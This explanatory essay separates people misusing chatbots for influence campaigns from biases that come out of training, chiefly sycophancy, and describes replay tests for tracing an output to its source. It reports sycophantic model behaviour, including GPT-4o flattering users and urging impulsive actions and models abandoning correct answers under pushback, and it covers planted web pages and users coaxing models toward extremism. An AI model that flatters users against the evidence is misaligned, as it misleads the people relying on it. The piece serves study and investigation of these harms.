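# Telling human misuse of AI from influence that comes from the AI's own dispositions

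## Two ways AI can distort what people believe

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots can distort what people believe in two ways. People can use one to write and spread their own messages, or the model can have a bias from how a company trained it, which then appears in conversations with users who never asked for it. Both can happen with the same product, and readers can rarely tell from a single answer which one they are seeing.

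### A campaign and a flatterer

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported in *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) that it had banned a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China. According to the report, the people behind the accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for text in English and Chinese, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds on several social media platforms. Their comments claimed that new AI data centers were raising electricity prices for average families. This was an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it.

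The other case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. These users had no connection with one another and no common cause. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

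In the first case, the campaigners had decided what Americans should hear about data centers before they opened ChatGPT. Without a chatbot, they would still have had the claim but would have spread it more slowly. We call this channel misuse, meaning that a person uses an AI system to produce or spread their own harmful message.

In the second case, no one was using the AI to spread a message. Users brought their own ideas, some of them bad, but the verdict that the ideas were good came from the model's disposition. A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's responses that training produced and that appears across many users without their asking for it. This one is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Sycophancy has no fixed content, so two people with opposite opinions can both get responses that agree with them.

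The two cases can't be told apart by whether the claims are false or whether the influence succeeds. The campaigners joined an argument that Americans were already having, and OpenAI judged that they had little or no effect on it, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). Other campaigns have more effect. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated it at the second-highest level of a scale for the impact of such campaigns, with evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. It is still channel misuse, because the operation had its purpose before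 it used a chatbot.

### How a disposition gets into a model

A language model's opinions come from training rather than being entered by hand. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and developers adjust its internal numbers (the weights) whenever the prediction is off. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, and it has learned patterns in how people write along with facts and grammar.

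A base model makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI describes two steps. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by humans or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine signals of whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts, and these choices shape how the finished model behaves.

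This process produces too many responses for people to score them all, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, usually choices between two answers, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model (or preference model) then scores the responses. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some developers now have AI systems supply part of the judgments.

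Whatever tendency comes out of this sits in the weights, so it's there for every user.

### Why rewarding answers that raters like produces agreement

The standard explanation of sycophancy is that the human preferences models are trained on are flawed. Ajeya Cotra proposed this hypothesis in a 2021 blog post, as did Ethan Perez and colleagues in a 2022 paper. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested it on assistants that people were using. They first showed that sycophancy was common in five of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

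They then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets on 23 features (more truthful, less assertive and so on), and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the human rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer, and no single feature changed its chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

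That's a mild lean, and it takes some mathematics to see how it could grow into a conspicuous habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. Here it is with invented numbers:

1. A user's message contains a mistaken belief. Raters see one answer that agrees and one that corrects, and 60% of them pick the one that agrees.
2. The reward model turns choices into scores. Under the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model), the log of the odds that one answer beats another equals the difference between their scores. Odds of 60 to 40 give agreement a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.
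3. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's answers. In the idealized case, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(*y*)), where *r* is the score and β measures how hard the training pushes. The odds of agreeing therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^β.
4. Suppose that the model agreed half the time before. At β = 1 it agrees 60% of the time, at β = 5 it agrees 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%.

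So a modest majority among raters can become near-uniform behavior in the model. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that started out agreeing with the mistake 1% of the time would reach only about 7% at β = 5. Even if raters usually prefer agreement, a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, because the effect depends on the average log-odds over many pairs.

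Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models tilt this way. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Reassuringly, the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of them. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

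It is less clear why raters would favor agreement. They may like an answer that feels supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own prompts, and the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on those clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

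### Which stage of training is responsible

Sharma and colleagues' results only partly support the claim people often take from them, that RLHF causes sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but picking answers by the preference model's score reduced two forms. Sycophancy was also present when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of it came from earlier stages of training.

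Two preprints from October 2026 follow the behavior through training, using open models whose intermediate versions researchers can download. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". They read off the probability of each option, which let them separate how far the line moved the model from how firmly it had held its answer. (Earlier studies mostly counted changed answers. That mixes the two up, and may be one reason why they contradict each other.)

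They found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, before any human had rated its answers. The base models even gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a speaker with a bad record. Base models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model did.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more versions, 741 from 30 lines of development, and their findings partly differ. In most of their lines, both behaviors appeared before post-training, which then increased or decreased them. A difference in their test could explain some of the disagreement. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, right or wrong, and then had the user push back. A model may abandon an answer more easily if it didn't produce that answer itself.

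In most of the models studied, post-training did determine which questions a model gives way to the user on. In one scenario, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct share the same 8-billion-parameter base model. When a user expressed a contrary opinion, the probability that Hermes-3 reversed its verdict on this case rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while for Meta's model it rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

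Preference training therefore seems to explain how sycophancy can grow, but not fully where it starts. Sycophancy may well have developed differently in commercial models. This dispute matters less for telling a disposition from misuse, because pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are all the developer's work, and the user had no say in any of them.

### System prompts, and who can change them

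A chatbot's answers depend on its system prompt as well as its training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company running the chatbot, which the model processes before anything the user types in each conversation. It might set a tone, rule out certain topics or tell the model how to treat contested questions. Rewriting it doesn't change the model's weights, so the company can do it in minutes and change the answers everyone gets.

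It helps to keep three roles apart:

- The **developer** trains the model and controls the weights.
- The **operator** runs a product on top of the model and writes the system prompt. A bank that builds a help desk on another company's model is an operator. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT.
- The **user** types the messages. Users normally can't edit the system prompt, and often can't see it. In ChatGPT they can add custom instructions, which affect only their own conversations.

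OpenAI used two of these controls to repair GPT-4o. Late on the Sunday after the launch, it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

A company can also use this control, or training itself, to make a chatbot lean a certain way on purpose. This is called provider-directed slant. It resembles misuse in that someone chose the message, but the choice was made by the company rather than a user. Cases that mix several sources are common enough to need their own classification.

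### What depends on the answer

Someone responding to a harmful output needs to identify its source first, because that determines where to look. According to HNGN, the accounts in the data center campaign showed prompts in Chinese for posts by supposed Americans, and the use of virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's block on access from China. An investigator could follow those traces to particular people. There was no such trail in April 2025. Ordinary people were asking for advice, and any one reply could pass for kindness, so the tendency became visible only across a great many conversations.

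The fix for one case wouldn't have worked for the other either. Banning accounts cut the campaigners off from ChatGPT, but there was nobody to ban for the flattery. Going back to an earlier GPT-4o dealt with the flattery, but it would not have stopped people from asking for political comments and getting them.

Responsibility also depends, at least at first, on whether the influence comes from misuse or from the AI's own disposition. OpenAI traced one of the two Chinese campaigns in its June report to people who probably worked at a private technology firm with provincial government clients, and the first questions about such a campaign are for them and whoever hired them. If the cause is a disposition, the questions are for the developer. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists several: who authorized each model update, whether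 the company has checked its training data for places where the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing, and whether it has compared flattering and unflattering versions to see which keeps more paying customers.

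## Sorting a harm by its source

The division between channel misuse and a model's disposition is a version of an older one between misuse and accidents. AI policy researchers commonly sorted risks this way by 2019, and they have argued since about what it leaves out.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe the two usual categories, misuse and accident, and then argue that they aren't enough. In misuse, people use AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malice. One of their examples is a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording) made to disrupt politics. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. By these definitions, the data center campaign was misuse and the flattering version of GPT-4o was an accident.

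Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that explanations in both categories tend to stop at the last step in a chain of causes. Their example was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

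Cases like this call for considering structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. A rough test is to imagine that one of the actors behaves better. If the risk stays about the same, the cause is at least partly structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

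Structure affects information harms in two directions. AI changes the conditions in which people communicate. When convincing text costs almost nothing to produce, readers have reason to doubt even honest posts, and removing any one dishonest poster hardly helps. Market conditions also shape AI. Companies that compete for users have a reason to train their models on what users like, and if one company stopped, its competitors would still have that reason. The GPT-4o update looked like a purely technical failure, but Uber's crash did too at first, so market conditions may also have contributed to the GPT-4o failure.

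*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, adds that structure is a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate category of risk. For example, mass misinformation from language models is misuse, because someone with bad intentions generates it. But it also has structural causes, because researchers had incentives to publish the models or the methods for training them. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

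### Coding harms by entity, intent and timing

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, tried to bring order to the many competing lists. The latest version of their database, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. They coded the risks that were clear enough on three points:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the harm.
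- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human acting intentionally after deployment, which includes channel misuse. The second most common, at 14%, was an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment. This is the closest fit for an unwanted disposition, although the disposition forms earlier, during training.

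A second list in the database sorts the same risks by type of harm. It puts disinformation campaigns under malicious actors and misuse, and sycophancy under false or misleading information, a category that Slattery and colleagues reserve for accidental harm. Sycophancy is listed there as a by-product of fine-tuning.

These percentages measure how people write about AI risks, not how often the harms happen. One reviewer coded each risk based on how its source presented it, and the team hasn't formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. So a change of wording can move a risk from one category to another. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the database, includes a warning that sycophantic assistants could lead people into a polarized "belief space" and lists the cause as "human".

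The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of actual harms, uses an automatic classifier to apply the same codes. By July 2026 the classifier had coded AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, a human as the main cause of 281 and "other" for 8. It had also coded 416 incidents as intentional. At least 127 incidents were therefore coded as both intentional and mainly caused by AI, even if every incident in the human and "other" groups was intentional. The classifier may sometimes record the tool as the cause instead of the person using it. Anyone using these codes to assign responsibility should read the incident reports themselves.

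### Sorting by what the developer intended

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, divided AI risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so.
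- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person or one system wouldn't have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason, one that lies in the model or its training and that the designers wouldn't endorse. The model doesn't have to be able to state the reason. Sycophancy qualifies, because the raters' preferences are part of the training and the model's guess about what the user thinks is part of the model. A joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. Shah and colleagues also classify it as a mistake when an AI system took sarcasm seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza.

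Shah and colleagues argue that an investigator can assess misalignment on given inputs by examining the model alone, because the reasons for it are intrinsic to the system. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, the investigator also has to look at how people use the model.

This approach is weak, at least for judging influence on beliefs, because its definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended. If a company deliberately trains its chatbot to favor its owner's politics, neither definition applies, because no user has misused the chatbot and the model is doing what the developer wanted. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas can overlap and don't cover every risk, and they were grouping risks by the defenses a developer could build. But leaving out this case is a large omission for someone judging a developer from outside.

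The three schemes therefore classify several ordinary cases differently, including web pages that someone plants for chatbots to find and repeat. Some of the placements below are the researchers' own, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda campaign | Misuse | Malicious actors and misuse | Misuse |
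| Sycophancy | Accident | Misinformation (accidental) | Misalignment |
| Provider-directed slant | Misuse | Intentional, with a human cause | No clear place |
| Planted web pages | Misuse | Security attack | Misuse or mistake |
| User who coaxes a model into extremism | Misuse | Security attack | Misuse |

Planted pages are hard to classify under the DeepMind scheme because the person who plants them isn't the one asking the chatbot a question. The planter is misusing the system indirectly, but from the asker's perspective the system has made a mistake, because it repeated a falsehood without detecting it.

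### The objection that "accident" hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, argued against sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. He was writing about human extinction (the "x-risk" of the title), but much of his argument also applies to smaller harms. Calling a disaster an accident, he argued, makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built and released the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. He thought most of the danger came from somewhat selfish people who fit neither description and would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

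Several people who replied disagreed with his reading of the word. John Wentworth associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, first author of the later DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to keep anyone from being blamed, because it suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger conceded the point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

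Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended the underlying distinction between outcomes that the people responsible for the system wanted and outcomes they didn't. Byrnes considered it necessary because newcomers tend to assume that AI risk means bad people using AI, however often he explains that he means something else. Krueger answered that a known side effect isn't an accident. He later clarified that he mainly objects to using the two words as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed with that objection.

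The law has finer terms for this. One comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five degrees:

1. Intent.
2. Oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect.
3. Recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of it.
4. Negligence, where the person should have known.
5. Accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

It's hard to put GPT-4o's flattery in the last group. Cotra's hypothesis had been public since 2021, and Sharma and colleagues' tests since 2023. In the same month as the update, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the framework it uses to assess risks before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. These facts don't prove negligence, which would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and what precautions were reasonable. But calling the flattery an accident would rule out negligence before anyone had investigated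 it.

### Five questions to ask in order

Someone with an actual output to explain needs a procedure that allows for more than one source. The following questions draw on all of these schemes:

1. **Did a person intend this message?** The person could be a user, an outsider or someone at the company.
2. **Would it appear without that person?** Picture the same chatbot without that person's prompts, web pages or instructions.
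3. **Does it appear for unconnected users?** They must have no link to one another and must not have asked for it.
4. **Did the provider want it?** The provider is the company running the chatbot, whether or not it trained the model.
5. **Does the harm arise only in aggregate?** Each answer might be harmless by itself.

Here are the usual answers for the five cases:

| Case | A person intended it | Appears without that person | Appears for unconnected users | The provider wanted it | Harm only in aggregate |
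|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda campaign | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sycophancy | No | The tendency does | Yes | Usually not | Partly |
| Provider-directed slant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Planted web pages | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| User who coaxes a model into extremism | Yes | No | Not without coaxing | No | No |

Every row except sycophancy has a person behind the message, so finding one does little to tell the cases apart. A propaganda campaign differs from slant and planted pages because only the campaigners get the message from the chatbot. Everyone else sees it later in a post or an article, and would get an ordinary answer if they asked the chatbot about the subject.

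Slant and planted pages can look identical to the public, because in both cases people who have never met ask ordinary questions and get the same loaded answer. The difference is whether the provider wanted that answer. Someone who mistakes planted pages for slant will accuse the company of pushing a view it doesn't hold, while someone who makes the opposite mistake will look for an outside propagandist who doesn't exist.

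The coaxing case can also be hard to sort. Suppose a user spends an hour steering a chatbot into praising an extremist movement, then posts a screenshot. This is channel misuse, because the user chose the message and it doesn't appear in other people's conversations. But if the same steering works for almost anyone, the model's readiness to give way is a disposition that the user exploited. The user's purpose matters too. Someone sincerely drifting toward the same movement, with the model agreeing at every step, could leave an almost identical transcript. This would be sycophancy, because that person had no message to spread.

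The question about aggregate harm comes last because answering yes adds a structural cause without changing the earlier answers. In an example from Shah and colleagues, everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, which could lock in one set of values. This could happen even if every piece of advice was reasonable and nobody at the company meant to promote those values.

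### Why sycophancy is a borderline case

Sycophancy combines the model's tendency to agree with an opinion supplied by the user. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked or disliked an argument and asked it to comment. The model's evaluation matched the user's view 80% of the time. A given evaluation might well have been different without the user's remark, so it came partly from the user.

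*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (roughly, fitting an answer to the person) and epistemic integrity (keeping it faithful to the evidence). It classifies sycophantic answers by target (what the model is aligning with), mechanism (how the answer is bent toward the user), and the severity of the result. Separating target from mechanism helps in finding the source of a harm, because the target comes from the user and the mechanism from training.

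It therefore helps to ask the five questions twice, once about the message and once about the tendency. The message "your business plan is brilliant" may appear in only one conversation, because only one user has that plan, but the habit of calling plans brilliant appears across conversations and no user caused it. The answers about the habit should usually count for more when choosing a remedy or assigning responsibility, since users do nothing wrong by having opinions. An exception is when a user knows about the habit and exploits it to manufacture an endorsement for others to see, which is again channel misuse.

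### Why provider-directed slant is human intent

As an example of provider-directed slant, suppose a company's owner wants its chatbot to speak well of a planned merger. The staff could reward favorable answers during training, which would make the slant a disposition in the model's weights. Or they could add a sentence to the system prompt, and the slant would last until someone deleted the sentence. In both cases, people who ask about the merger get the owner's message and probably don't know that anyone chose it.

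Slant is deliberate, like misuse, but it appears across the model's conversations, like a disposition, so there are no suspicious accounts to find. An investigator who looks only for malicious users will miss it, and one who finds the lean but assumes it is a training error will report it to the company that introduced it on purpose.

Some slant is innocent. For example, customers expect a bank's chatbot to recommend the bank's own accounts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as one of four features relevant to manipulation, along with incentive, intent and harm. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. The bank's customers can allow for its interest in the sale, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a merger has no reason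 to make such an allowance.

It can be hard to establish what the provider wanted. An employee may have inserted a slant without approval, a possibility that came up in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A company can also benefit from outcomes it did not choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers may intend manipulation, but that it may also come from a badly specified training objective or a design meant to keep users engaged. In the last case, the company wants the engagement and may not care which opinions produce it.

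Carroll and colleagues' distinction between incentive and intent helps here. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if its behavior can be understood as reasoning or planning toward an objective. The incentive alone can produce flattery. Carroll and colleagues also stress that talking about a system's intent doesn't absolve its designers.

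*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the intention behind an AI system's influence: the designer, the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects relate to Krueger's point about known side effects. A company may release a chatbot that flatters people without having wanted the flattery. If it then learns that the flattery keeps people subscribing and leaves it in place, the flattery becomes close to obliquely intended, even though the model hasn't changed.

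## Testing whether an output came from the user, the instructions or the model

An investigator can partly answer the five questions with replay tests. A replay test asks the chatbot a question again with one element changed, such as the user's wording, the system prompt or the model version, to see whether that element caused the output.

There is no settled procedure for tracing an output to the user, the instructions or the model, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. A sensible order is to save evidence that may soon disappear, then vary what the user controls, then vary what the company controls, and finally compare the results with those from other models and other users.

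### Save the conversation and the version

A screenshot of one answer isn't enough to work with. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need. They were writing about AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, but most of the list also applies to chatbots:

- the user's prompts, the system prompt and the model's responses, with times
- any web pages or other outside text that the model received
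- the exact version of the model and of the system around it
- settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words
- the developer's change logs, which can show whether a recent update introduced the problem

A user can save the conversation, the date, the displayed model name and any custom instructions. The company holds the remaining records and may soon delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which the company stored nothing. An outside investigator should therefore ask the company to preserve its records before starting any tests.

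Sometimes the saved conversation is enough to show where an output came from. If the user typed "write a post saying that the vote was rigged", the message came from the user, and the only remaining test is how readily the model complies with such requests.

### Change one thing at a time

Each replay needs a new conversation, with memory and custom instructions off. It also needs many repetitions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

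1. Ask the question in neutral words. If the claim disappears, something in the original conversation probably prompted it. If it persists, the user's wording wasn't necessary.
2. Add a user's opinion, for the claim in some replays and against it in others. If the claim becomes more common when the user favors it and less common when the user opposes it, sycophancy is contributing.
3. Remove the system prompt, or swap it for a plain one. If the claim mostly disappears, the operator's instructions are contributing, and restoring them a sentence at a time may show which one matters. The New York Times compared system prompts in this way when it tested Grok in 2025.
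4. Switch off web retrieval, the feature that lets a chatbot search for pages and use them in its answer. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a page, and the saved conversation may show which.
5. Try earlier versions of the model with the same instructions. If the claim starts with a particular version, something in that update probably causes it.
6. Try other developers' models. If they make the claim equally often, the likely cause is something they share, such as text that is common on the web. If they don't, the cause is probably specific to this product.
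7. Check whether unconnected users saw the same thing. If they did, the cause is probably not in any one user's conversation. People who copied a prompt from a viral post don't count as unconnected.

The results of varying the user's opinion can be hard to interpret. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that several could confuse it with something else. If a user says she is a doctor and gets a more technical answer, that may be reasonable personalization. If a model drops its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", the answer may have been unstable. An investigator can check for instability by adding an irrelevant remark of about the same length as the opinion, such as what the user had for lunch. If the remark changes the answers as much as the opinion does, agreement with the user isn't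 a good explanation.

A user's view can have a large effect on the output, so it's worth testing even when the instructions look suspicious. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often hints in a prompt moved 12 open reasoning models to the hinted answer. The average rate ranged from 20% to 45% across models, and hints designed to trigger sycophancy were among the most influential.

An investigator who has obtained a system prompt has to run it as a system prompt, because pasting it into the chat as an ordinary message isn't an equivalent test. *Position is Power* (2025) compared the effect of the same demographic information in both positions, and every model in the study gave more biased descriptions of people when the information was in the system prompt.

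### An invented example

In this invented example, a home-goods retailer runs a chatbot on another company's model. A customer complains that the chatbot told him his town's tap water was unsafe, although the water is safe. An investigator asks the chatbot a neutral question about the town's water 200 times, then asks it another 200 times under each of three changed conditions.

| Condition | Answers with the claim | Share | Difference from the neutral question, in percentage points (95% interval) |
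|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, normal chatbot | 46 of 200 | 23% | |
| User says he thinks the water is unsafe | 52 of 200 | 26% | 3 higher (5 lower to 11 higher) |
| Neutral question, no system prompt | 6 of 200 | 3% | 20 lower (14 to 26 lower) |
| Neutral question, another developer's model with no system prompt | 4 of 200 | 2% | 21 lower (15 to 27 lower) |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw in 200 answers. If the investigator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, the usual approximation is:

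(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For the system prompt, the difference is 0.23 − 0.03 = 0.20. The square root is 0.032, and 1.96 times that is 0.063, so the interval runs from about 14 to 26 percentage points.

The user's opinion made little difference. The interval includes both zero and 11 points, so there may be no effect, but the test doesn't rule out some sycophancy. The investigator would need roughly 3,200 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. That isn't worth doing here, because even an 11-point effect is smaller than the lowest plausible effect of the system prompt, 14 points.

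The chatbot and the other developer's model differ in both training and instructions, so we can't tell from the gap between them which is responsible. It is more useful to compare the two models without system prompts. They then make the claim in 3% and 2% of answers, a difference of 1 percentage point (interval −2 to 4). The underlying model therefore looks fairly ordinary on this question, and the retailer's instructions explain most of the problem.

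If the customer asked a similar question, the investigator can also use these results to estimate how likely it is that the instructions caused the claim in his answer. The claim appears 23% of the time with the instructions and 3% without them. If the instructions never prevent a claim that would otherwise have appeared, then about 20 of every 23 answers with the claim, or 87%, contain it because of the instructions. The investigator can't tell whether this customer's answer was one of the other three.

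Suppose the system prompt contains the sentence "Remind customers why they might need a water filter." This instruction doesn't mention unsafe water, but a model following it could easily bring up unsafe water as a reason.

### Why a replay can mislead

The example assumes that the investigator can see and remove the system prompt, that nothing changed between the complaint and the tests, and that each cause acts separately. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

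The most basic problem is sampling noise, because a chatbot normally picks each word partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the underlying probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, because servers process each request alongside other people's and may send it to different hardware. If a claim appears 23% of the time, there is a 46% chance that it won't appear in three attempts. A company's failure to reproduce an answer in a few attempts is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it.

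Repeating a question more times doesn't remove the effect of its wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that even removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. Two hundred answers to a single wording give a precise result for that wording only, so it's better to spread them over ten or twenty neutral versions of the question.

#### No access to the prompt or the old version

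Users of a public chatbot usually can't switch off its system prompt or go back to last month's version. Outsiders often use the API instead, which lets software send requests directly to the model, normally without the chatbot's system prompt. But the API and the chatbot can behave quite differently.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. They turned off memory, used a fresh browser for each trial and sent matching requests within seconds of each other. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the chatbot, so testing only through the API would have understated the chatbot's sycophancy.

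Testing through the API can also overstate how badly a model behaves in the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. Because the error can go in either direction, investigators can't apply a standard correction.

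Adding the system prompt to the API requests doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' prompts, the average gap in scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and other hidden parts of the product, such as routing between models, may matter too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that auditing a copy of a chatbot may not be meaningful if the auditors don't know the base model or the system prompt, and advises testing how faithful the copy is. In the tap-water case, an outsider should first check that the copy makes the claim in about 23% of answers. If it doesn't, they can't learn much about the real chatbot by removing the prompt from the copy.

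#### Silent updates

The model may also have changed since the incident. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. The model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October under the same model name.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes on a larger scale. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) and tracked the probabilities of the first word fragment in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, including one among 14 endpoints from xAI and none among 19 from OpenAI. None of the providers they contacted explained the changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

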